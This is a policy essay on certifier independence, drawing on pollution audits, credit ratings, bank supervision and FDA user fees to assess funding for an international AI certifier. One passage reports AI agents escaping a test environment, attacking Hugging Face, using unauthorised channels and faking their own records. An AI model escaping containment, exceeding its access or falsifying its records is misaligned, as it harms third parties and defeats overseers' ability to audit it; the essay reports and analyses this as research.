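A certifier paid by six developers would have a reason to be lenient with them, but it might not be. The best evidence comes from a study of pollution auditors in India, in which researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors and then had the pollution measured again. Credit ratings and bank supervision provide weaker evidence, though some of those cases look more like an AI certifier.

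### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

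Hardly anyone trusted those reports. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that a report could cost as little as $200–300 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Plants paid about $480 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At the prices plants paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

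The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit these audits. They chose 233 plants at random for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
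- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the plants still under the old rules, so the researchers could check the auditors in both groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
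| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat visits | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules got rid of about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors had also tended to report numbers just inside the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings fell in that range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings, so some false reporting continued.

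Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the rules gave them a reason to.

The plants also polluted less, though this result is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when extreme readings from a few very dirty plants are given less weight, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

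The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit. An honest AI certifier might similarly change developers' behaviour only where governments act on its refusals to certify.

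The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change on its own. Auditors were already reporting more pollution at these plants in the first year, before the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus can't explain the whole increase. Reported pollution then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a recent repeat visit to one of their clients.

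No comparable evidence separates the effect of random assignment from that of the central pool. The researchers think the parts depended on each other, because a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one even if somebody else paid, and an auditor whom nobody checked could take the higher fee and keep making up numbers.

The pool in Gujarat also differed from the one that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI because the researchers raised the money for it themselves. The experiment shows that auditors became more honest when plants neither chose nor paid them and somebody checked their work, but it didn't test a pool that the plants paid into and could threaten to stop funding.

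### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. American rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the 1970s they moved to issuer-pays, in which the company that issues a bond chooses an agency and pays it for the rating. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds.

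Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While S&P charged investors, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. If they had risen because companies became safer, Moody's ratings should have risen too, and the gap would have remained.

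Jiang and colleagues reported that the average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain unless fees influenced the ratings.

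But higher ratings aren't always worse. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a study of the same period, points out that a paying client may give the agency more private information. It found that, after the change, agencies paid by issuers became better and quicker at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors. The issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose partly because it had learned good things about the companies.

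Both explanations could be partly right. An agency might know more about its clients and still favour the most valuable ones in borderline cases. The information argument is also weaker for an AI certifier, because a law could require developers to open their records whether or not they paid a fee.

Long relationships also seem to create bias. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had used a rating agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, since they paid less for those companies' bonds. One explanation is that companies gradually learn what to show the agency. An AI certifier would examine the same few developers repeatedly, so their staff would have many chances to learn what its examiners look for.

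Charging someone other than the company being rated may only change whom the agency wants to please. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but face rules that make poorly rated ones expensive to hold, so a generous rating helps them too. This finding supports the earlier worry about government money.

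### What official inquiries found about 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into mortgage-backed securities, then bundled pieces of those into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Investors relied on the rating agencies to judge both. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the three main agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011) reports that Moody's and S&P could earn up to $135,000 for rating a mortgage-backed security and up to $750,000 for rating a collateralized debt obligation. Internal emails showed that staff expected some ratings not to last, and that the agencies delayed tougher criteria to protect their market share. The agencies later downgraded to junk more than 90% of the top ratings they had given to mortgage-backed securities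 in 2006 and 2007.

This is strong evidence that the ratings were bad and that commercial pressure affected them, but weaker evidence on how much of the failure came from issuers paying for ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's account of Moody's lists pressure from paying clients alongside flawed computer models, a chase for market share, too few resources and a lack of meaningful public oversight. An agency with flawed models would have made many of the same mistakes whoever paid it. There was also no similar group of investor-paid agencies for comparison.

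Issuer-pays survived the financial crisis, and the Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank, the main reform law of 2010, did little to change it. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the model, concluding that it gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, despite the possible conflict of interest. The paper notes that even among mortgage securities and CDOs, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

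That defence wouldn't help an AI certifier much, because it is about the order of the ratings. An agency can rank every bond correctly and still rate all of them too highly. Suppose an examiner correctly ranks ten AI models from safest to most dangerous, and only the safest five deserve approval. If the examiner approves eight, three dangerous models reach the market despite the correct ranking.

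### Public examiners can be lenient too

The Senate inquiry also looked at the Office of Thrift Supervision, a public regulator that resembled a certifier with few payers. It was the main regulator of Washington Mutual, a $300 billion bank that supplied 15% of its budget. The regulator recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2003 and 2008. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, it didn't consider enforcement action until the bank began losing substantial sums in 2008. The regulator's director called the bank a "constituent" and was apologetic when he told the bank's chief executive that action was coming.

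Washington Mutual's share of its regulator's budget was only half that of the largest payer in the six-firm example, but this is a single case that investigators picked because the bank collapsed. The regulator also had rivals, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission criticised the government for letting financial firms choose their preferred regulators, in "a race to the weakest supervisor". So the case can't separate the effect of one big payer from the fear that the payer would switch regulators.

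*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how federal and state examiners judge the same American banks under the same rules. The comparison is possible because the two groups must take turns conducting routine examinations at fixed intervals, so neither the bank nor the examiners can arrange for a lenient team to arrive in a difficult year.

Seru explains in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. States with more lenient supervision also had more bank failures, which suggests that federal examiners were not simply too harsh. Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of the difference in ratings to capture by the local industry and part to differences in staff.

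The study does not isolate the effect of funding, because state and federal regulators differ in many other ways. But it shows that examiners can be lenient even when a bank can't choose who conducts its next examination. A certifier wouldn't become strict just because developers had no say in which examiners it chose.

### Four ways to get a lenient verdict

These cases mix four mechanisms. A client can choose a certifier with a reputation for leniency, leave a strict one after a bad verdict, offer a fee that depends on the verdict, or buy other services whose revenue the certifier doesn't want to lose.

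| | Pollution auditors under the old rules | Rating agencies before 2008 | One compulsory AI certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the certifier | Yes | Yes | No |
| Client can leave | Yes | Yes | Only by leaving the market |
| Fee depends on the verdict | Sometimes, probably | In effect, on some deals | Only with an approval fee |
| Certifier sells other services | Not part of the study | Possible | Only if its rules allow it |

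**Choice** is the easiest to remove, since a developer can't shop around if there is only one certifier. But choice could return if the certifier hired outside teams and let developers pick from a list, because a team known for harshness would get less work. It could also return if the certifier accepted approvals from national regulators, since a developer might submit its model in the country with the easiest examination. Trager and colleagues' plan to certify countries would need to guard against this.

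A developer could easily leave a voluntary scheme, but not one whose certificate was compulsory in markets it needed. Even then, a developer with enough political influence might persuade governments to set up a competing certifier. Rating agencies and auditors worry about losing clients to existing rivals, but an international certifier could also worry about governments creating a new one.

**Fees that depend on the verdict** are also avoidable if the certifier doesn't charge approval fees. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings. An annual levy on AI revenue could still depend partly on the verdict, because a refusal would reduce sales. At a rate of 0.1%, a refusal that cost a developer $10 billion in sales would cost the certifier $10 million. The certifier could avoid this by setting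 its budget first and adjusting the rate to raise that amount.

**Other services** that Arthur Andersen sold to Enron gave it a reason to keep Enron happy. A certifier might be tempted to sell advice on how to pass its tests, or private trial examinations. It would then have a financial reason to please the developers that bought the most advice, and it might have to fail a model that its own staff had helped prepare. It could avoid these conflicts by publishing free technical guidance for every developer instead of selling these services, which would meet much of the same need.

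Having no rival would create a different problem. In testimony to the US Senate, Coffee (2008), a scholar of corporate law, described credit ratings as "regulatory licenses". Many institutions could not buy a bond without an investment-grade rating, so issuers would keep paying the agencies even if nobody respected their judgment. A compulsory AI certifier wouldn't have to please developers to keep their business, but they would likewise have to keep paying it even if its verdicts were inaccurate.

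### How much applies to AI

Pollution auditors and rating agencies were private firms competing for clients, so an auditor in Gujarat who refused to falsify a reading could lose the job to one who would. A single certifier wouldn't face that pressure, so the 29-point gap in Gujarat is a poor estimate of how lenient it would be. Its gap would probably be smaller if the certificate were compulsory.

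Another part of the objection is that these firms had many clients, but that difference makes the AI case more worrying. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 plants a year, so a team at full capacity would lose about 7% of its work if one plant left. In the six-firm example, the largest payer provides 30% of the certifier's income. Plants could get false reports without providing that large a share of an auditor's income, although an auditor who pleased one plant could also expect to attract others.

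Having fewer competitors might make a certifier's reputation more valuable. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets can have better incentives, even when the firms they audit hire them. But they think recent American history shows that even very concentrated markets need public oversight to keep reports reliable. For example, three credit rating agencies dominated their market and still gave top ratings to bad securities.

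Verdicts on AI are also harder to check, so a lenient AI certifier could go unnoticed for longer than a lenient pollution auditor. Engineers could return to a factory and measure the same pollutant in the same place, and investors eventually find out whether a bond defaults. AI testing has few such settled measurements, so if a second team of examiners disagreed with the first, the first might have been lenient, or the two might have used different but reasonable tests.

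I think the most useful lesson from Gujarat is that the same auditors gave different reports when their incentives changed. A certifier should not depend on AI examiners being cleverer or more principled than the average pollution auditor, though they may be. The evidence is strongest against letting developers choose and pay their own examiners. There is much less evidence on a compulsory levy paid to one public body, because none of these studies tested that arrangement. Drug regulators may be a closer match, and much of the concern about them is over what companies get when they negotiate the fees.

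### AI auditors so far

AI companies already pay some of the organisations that assess their models. The most detailed recent discussion of those auditors' independence is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), written by more than 40 researchers, many of them from organisations that evaluate AI or study its governance. The researchers want a ban on payments that depend on an audit's result, but they don't think that would be enough, because an auditor might still expect a good report to bring more work or continued access to models.

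Other professions sometimes treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15%, and more than ten to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many frontier developers. In the six-firm example, two developers would each pay more than 15% of the fees, and all six would pay at least 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other clients as well, though this would be hard for a single certifier of frontier AI.

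They also discuss payment by insurers, regulators' funds and industry-wide levies, but recommend none of these because there is so little evidence on how well they work. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but only if they would have to pay for the damage, and a large enough AI disaster could bankrupt them. The group wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

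Brundage and colleagues also warn that assessors may soften their criticism to keep access to future models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026) reports that AI firms are still reluctant to grant access and that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents.

Research on AI auditing hasn't yet shown how lenient paid auditors are. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits of how AI components work together in larger systems. Most had no external, independent auditor, and more than 66% were concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents didn't specify an auditor's role. Testing whether payment changes verdicts would be hard because so many of these audits haven't produced any.

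*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports explain how the auditor was selected and paid, what the contract said and whether the company might have shopped around for a favourable opinion. Confidential contracts sometimes hide even the evaluator's identity. If enough evaluators published these details, researchers could compare verdicts on the same models from evaluators with different funding, much as Jiang and colleagues did with bonds.

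## How developers could bargain over fees

A developer that had to pay one public certifier couldn't take its model to a more lenient one, but it could still bargain whenever the certifier set or renewed its fees. American drug companies have been in this position since 1992. They can't choose another national regulator, and they can't pay the FDA more for an approval than for a rejection. But every five years their trade associations negotiate with the FDA over how much they will pay and what the agency will promise in return.

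### What drug companies pay

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, known as PDUFA, lets the FDA charge companies for reviewing their drugs. A company pays an application fee when it submits a drug, whatever the verdict, and an annual programme fee for products that the FDA has already approved. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the current rates, for fiscal years that begin in October:

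| Charge | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual programme fee | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Application fees supplied about a third of this income until 2017. The law now requires the FDA to set its rates so that application fees bring in 20% and annual fees 80%, according to a notice in the Federal Register. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives a base revenue of about $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027, before inflation and other adjustments. On that base, annual fees would bring in $1.2 billion and application fees $300 million, so a year with few applications would do little damage to the budget.

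The annual fee gives the FDA little financial incentive to approve drugs, even though companies owe it only on approved products. The FDA sets the fee by dividing the revenue it is due by the number of payments it expects. One more approved drug therefore slightly lowers the fee on each product and hardly changes the agency's income.

Fees of all kinds supplied almost half of the FDA's budget in fiscal 2024, according to *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025). They covered 69% of the budget for small-molecule drugs, which include most pills, and 53% for biologics such as antibodies. The 65% that AI Now cites for the whole agency is therefore probably a figure for drugs alone.

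### How the talks work

The FDA's power to collect drug fees ends on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. Talks on the next agreement, PDUFA VIII, ran from November 2025 until spring 2026, and minutes of 15 May 2026 record that the technical discussions had ended, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. The FDA published a draft in August and must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. Congress makes the final decision, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

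The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, compared with three with patients, consumer advocates and other outsiders. The count exaggerates the difference, because several industry groups met in parallel on separate subjects. Still, three meetings are too few for an outsider to follow every clause through several drafts.

The sessions cover the FDA's general work, not its decisions on particular drugs. On 28 January 2026, for example, five FDA officials met six industry representatives, including one from Johnson & Johnson and one from Amgen. The minutes, in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), give the purpose as "finalizing counterproposal language" on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale. FDA minutes also show that in finance meetings, companies asked for a more detailed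 breakdown of the agency's costs and reviewed the draft finance section.

The draft agreement combines money with promises about how the FDA will work. The agency would prioritise reviewing the plans for a drug's main trials, explain any refusal to meet face to face, and issue guidance by set dates. It could extend a review deadline once, at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains that base revenue would fall by about $48 million, mostly through administrative savings, and that the cap on the FDA's financial reserve would fall too. Whichever side wanted the lower cap, a smaller reserve would give the FDA more reason to get the next agreement renewed on time.

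Governments can also use fee negotiations to promote domestic industry. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the FDA's proposed "America First" fee incentives became one of two major issues in the talks. Under the draft, a company that had run an early trial in the United States would pay half the normal application fee, saving about $2.3 million at present rates. Only US-based companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. A government could ask an international AI certifier for a similar discount on models trained in its own data centres.

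### Faster reviews

Before 1992, the FDA took an average of 29 months to review a new drug application, and treatments for diseases such as HIV/AIDS could be delayed for years. Hayes puts current review times at 12 months for a standard review and six months for a priority one. The fees paid for more reviewers, and companies got review deadlines in return.

Some of the gain in speed also came from moving drugs into faster queues and asking for less evidence at first. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that the average number of approvals with priority review had more than doubled since PDUFA began. More than one in ten new drug approvals used an accelerated route, which accepts indirect evidence of benefit, such as a change in a blood test, before there is proof that patients live longer or feel better.

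Even so, the fees bought something valuable. An AI certifier that kept every developer waiting 29 months would be useless, because the developer would probably have replaced its model by the time it was approved.

### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two co-authors published the best-known evidence that PDUFA's deadlines affect safety. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter corrected them but kept the conclusion, arguing that the agency's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures for 1993 to 2005. The 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, such as one that led to the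 FDA's strongest warning label, compared with 5% for other drugs.

At face value, that is about 13 of 88 drugs, compared with about four at a 5% rate. Nine extra drugs with severe problems matter a great deal to patients, but reclassifying a few of them could change the statistics.

The FDA denied that reviewers would approve a drug before it was ready just to meet a deadline. Its head of drug evaluation, Janet Woodcock, called the deadlines "guidelines", and a spokesman said managers had permission to miss one if necessary, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. That permission helps, but reviewers still know the agency reports how often it meets its targets.

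*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a larger follow-up study, again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the study contained several clear errors and left out other likely explanations. After cleaning the data and accounting for those explanations, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval just before a deadline and safety problems. Nardinelli worked at the FDA when the dispute began, so both sides had some stake in the result.

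Later work suggests that reviewers may hurry even without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examined drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for about 19% of them, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before big holidays, but only where people celebrated them. American approvals jumped in the week before Thanksgiving and Asian ones before Lunar New Year.

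Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, including more deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were harder to review or that companies had timed their applications to arrive in a busy month. By a rough calculation, the rushed approvals led to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. But the researchers couldn't measure how many patients gained from earlier access, so the total effect on health could still be positive.

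There is stronger evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together than that PDUFA's deadlines made drugs less safe. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, describes Carpenter and colleagues' results only as suggesting "a potential link". Cohen and colleagues' results also mean that abolishing fees wouldn't stop examiners from rushing to decide applications before Christmas. But a fee agreement that adds deadlines gives examiners more occasions to rush.

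### Critics and reformers

Danny Finley, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds*, argues that user fees expose the FDA to industry influence without protecting it from politicians. The president can still dismiss FDA staff, and the agency stops collecting the fees during government shutdowns. Finley blames a close relationship with industry for weak approvals, citing Aduhelm and Elevidys. The FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of its expert committee. It approved Elevidys, for a muscle-wasting disease, after the drug had missed the main target of its final trial, and later restricted it after two teenagers taking it died of liver failure.

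Those cases show that the FDA can approve drugs on poor evidence, but not that fees made it do so. Patient groups also press for approvals, as Cohen and colleagues note, and an FDA official overruled the reviewers on Elevidys. The two drugs also may not be typical. According to the same review of research on FDA decisions, the agency usually follows its expert committees, and when the two disagree, the agency is more often the cautious one.

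Finley gives a better example of bargaining from the 2012 renewal, when manufacturers negotiated for the FDA to consider evidence from outside the usual controlled trials. Some observers feared this would lower standards. Such a change can affect hundreds of later decisions without anyone asking for a favour on a particular drug.

Therese Ziaks and colleagues at Yale want to keep the fees but reform them. They think the FDA needs the money to do its job, given its large layoffs and the proposed cuts to its public funding. They would let patients and other outsiders into the talks with industry, and have the FDA publish answers to comments on the draft agreement. During the previous negotiation, which took more than a year, the FDA held only six meetings with public stakeholders, although the law called for one a month. The Yale group accepts that opening the talks could slow them, but points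 out that private talks have also run late.

BIO, a biotechnology trade association, wants Congress to renew on time the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The July 2025 proposal to lower them came from the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, not from industry, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*. Companies may well prefer to pay more if the money gets them quicker and more predictable decisions.

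For an AI certifier with no other reliable income, the Yale reforms look better than abolishing fees. Abolishing them would remove one source of influence, but the certifier would also lose the examiners the fees pay for. Opening the talks would make unreasonable requests easier to notice, though developers would keep their bargaining power.

### What AI developers could ask for

AI developers would have an even stronger reason than drug companies to pay for speed, because their products go out of date faster. Suppose a developer pays the certifier $60 million a year and expects a new model to earn $12 billion in its first year. Raising the fee by half would cost the developer $30 million, which is less than the model's average sales in one day. It could offer the increase if the certifier promised to finish 90% of reviews within 30 days.

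The offer might be good for everyone. A review that needs 300 days of one person's work takes 30 days with ten examiners and 15 with twenty, if they can divide the work neatly. But extra examiners can't speed up some tests. Checking whether an AI agent stays within its instructions during a two-week project takes at least two weeks.

The trouble would come near the end of the year if the certifier had 30 models to review and had already finished three late, because one more late review would break its promise. An examiner with doubts about the next model would know that an extra week of testing could count against the certifier at the next renewal. Refusing the model would also meet the deadline, but the examiner would have to defend the refusal to an angry developer, whereas an approval would probably attract no complaint for months.

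Developers could also ask for narrower tests. They might accept a higher levy if the certifier tested only whether models help with weapons and cyberattacks, and not whether they try to deceive users. Or they might agree to reviews before release but not to reviews of models they use only in-house.

Complaints from competitors are a useful safeguard against favouritism. If OpenAI persuaded a certifier to pass one dangerous model, Google and Anthropic would want to know why theirs had failed. But they would have little reason to object if the certifier removed the same test for all three companies, since each would save time. The safeguard is therefore almost useless when the whole industry negotiates together.

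The same applies to standards. A certifier would need developers' advice, because they know their own models best. It might agree to consult them before changing a test, as Hassabis suggests for the early stages of an American body. But if developers could wait to see the new standard before agreeing to next year's fees, the certifier would find it hard to ignore their advice.

Developers could put pressure on the certifier by negotiating slowly. Suppose the certifier spends $200 million a year and has $50 million in reserve when its funding agreement expires. It could work for three months without a new agreement, and some examiners would look for other jobs well before the money ran out. Drug companies have a reason to settle with the FDA because they also suffer if it can't review their products. AI developers would have the same reason if approval were compulsory, but under a voluntary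 scheme they could keep selling while the certifier ran short of money.

A developer with another certifier available could threaten to take its money there. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the state's legislature passed a bill in August 2026, SB 813, that would have the state certify independent organisations to test frontier models. Several such organisations could spread the work and catch one another's mistakes. But if an international certifier accepted their results, developers could mention this alternative whenever the certifier asked for a higher fee or a longer review, even if they never used it.

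### Paying with credits, access and staff

Developers can also help a certifier without giving it money, by letting it use their models, paying for its computing or lending it experts. They could later withdraw any of this help. An investigation of OpenAI in 2026 shows how much this can matter.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

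METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, by its own estimate. Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. At the salary cost assumed earlier, $400,000 a year, their time there was worth about $31,000. That figure excludes their work elsewhere, but computing was clearly a large part of the cost.

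METR doesn't depend on OpenAI to survive. Nearly all its income comes from donations. It accepts free computing from AI companies but takes no money from them or from donors who work at frontier developers. AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* reports that METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. The credits were worth about 0.6% of that.

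The credits did shape how the researchers worked, though. The three of them couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts of what the agents had done, so they had AI models do much of the analysis. The credits were for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran some of the agents in the test. METR found that it sometimes missed agents faking parts of their own records, probably because the faking was so complicated. Nothing suggests that OpenAI rigged the analysis, but an examiner should ideally be able to check one developer's model with another company's.

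OpenAI's control over access mattered more than the credits. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. They left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the company's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' private reasoning, whereas METR's confidential version had more than 100.

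METR got concessions too. OpenAI had planned two days of access but invited the researchers back twice. It also raised the limits on how fast they could use its models and gave them much more data after they pointed out gaps. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted in the text.

METR discloses in a footnote that it knew a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. It stands by its findings. But it faced this pressure even though it had refused payment and could easily have survived without the credits.

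A certifier could avoid depending on free computing by paying for it. Thirty reviews a year, each using $400,000 worth of computing, would cost $12 million, or 6% of a $200 million budget. The certifier would still need a law guaranteeing access to unreleased models, similar to the laws that let air accident investigators examine a wreck without the airline's permission.

Borrowed staff are harder to replace than credits. If developers lent a certifier ten of its 50 technical examiners and recalled them during a dispute, the certifier would lose a fifth of its technical staff even if no developer had missed a payment. Examiners on loan might also hesitate to fail a model from the company they expected to return to. Lending staff to build general tools, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, is less risky than lending them to decide which models pass.

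### Who would approve the deal

Defenders of negotiated fees can reply that bargaining is less dangerous when people can see it and an elected legislature has the last word. The FDA publishes minutes of its talks, invites comments on the draft and sends the result to Congress, which can change it or add new policies. If AI developers asked for an easier test in talks like these, journalists and rival experts could find out and object.

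This is a good reason to prefer open talks, but the American process is only partly open. The minutes are summaries, and one records that "FDA answered Industry's clarifying questions" without listing them. The public saw the full draft of PDUFA VIII only after the technical talks had ended. Congress should receive it about eight months before the current fees expire. It can demand changes, but rejecting the draft that late would put many drug reviewers' salaries at risk, which gives it a strong reason not to reopen everything.

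The member governments of an international certifier could take the place of Congress by meeting as an assembly and voting on each fee agreement, as the members of the oil pollution funds already do on their levies. Most members would have no frontier developer, so they would gain little from a deal that was easy on the industry. That might make them stricter than Congress, which has to think about American jobs and companies. But the few governments with large developers could threaten to leave if they lost the vote. Delegates from small countries also might not have the staff to judge whether 30 days is long enough to test a model.

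National parliaments would have more democratic authority, but requiring all of them to agree would be slow and risky. If 26 parliaments each had an independent 98% chance of approving a deal, the chance of unanimous approval would be about 59%. The certifier could run out of money while waiting for the last few votes. A majority vote would avoid giving each parliament a veto. If the old fees stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, developers would gain nothing by delaying.

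## Whether American and Chinese firms could pay the same certifier

An assembly that voted on fees would need both the United States and China as members, because nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese. The law would have to let firms from both countries pay the certifier. Both governments would also have to let it examine the models, and each would have to trust verdicts from a body that the other side helped to fund. Payment is probably the easiest of the three to arrange.

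### What the law allows

American and Chinese firms already pay fees to the same international body, the World Intellectual Property Organization. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, has for years been the biggest user of the organization's international patent system, and American companies such as Qualcomm pay the same fees. Huawei kept filing after the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2019, which restricts exports to a company but doesn't stop the company from making payments.

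Most US measures against Chinese AI developers also leave them free to pay a certifier. Commerce added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025. Reuters reported that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms for the list later that year, but that the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (cited in Global Times, *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek*, 2026). The Pentagon calls Alibaba and Baidu "Chinese military companies", a label both reject (Liu, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, 2026). The label mainly keeps the Pentagon from buying from them, though Chinese firms fear that tougher sanctions will follow.

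Full financial sanctions, by contrast, could stop a Chinese firm's fee from reaching the certifier. The US Treasury keeps a list of people and companies whose assets Americans must freeze. If it added F, the smaller Chinese firm in the six-payer example, an American bank that handled F's $20 million payment would have to block it. A Swiss account would offer limited protection, because most dollar payments pass through banks in the United States. The certifier could bill in euros or Swiss francs, or ask for an exemption. In 2022 the Treasury exempted the official business of the UN and several other international organisations from many of its sanctions programmes. A certifier created by treaty could plausibly get the same exemption, but a private body like the planned Standards Authority would have a weaker case.

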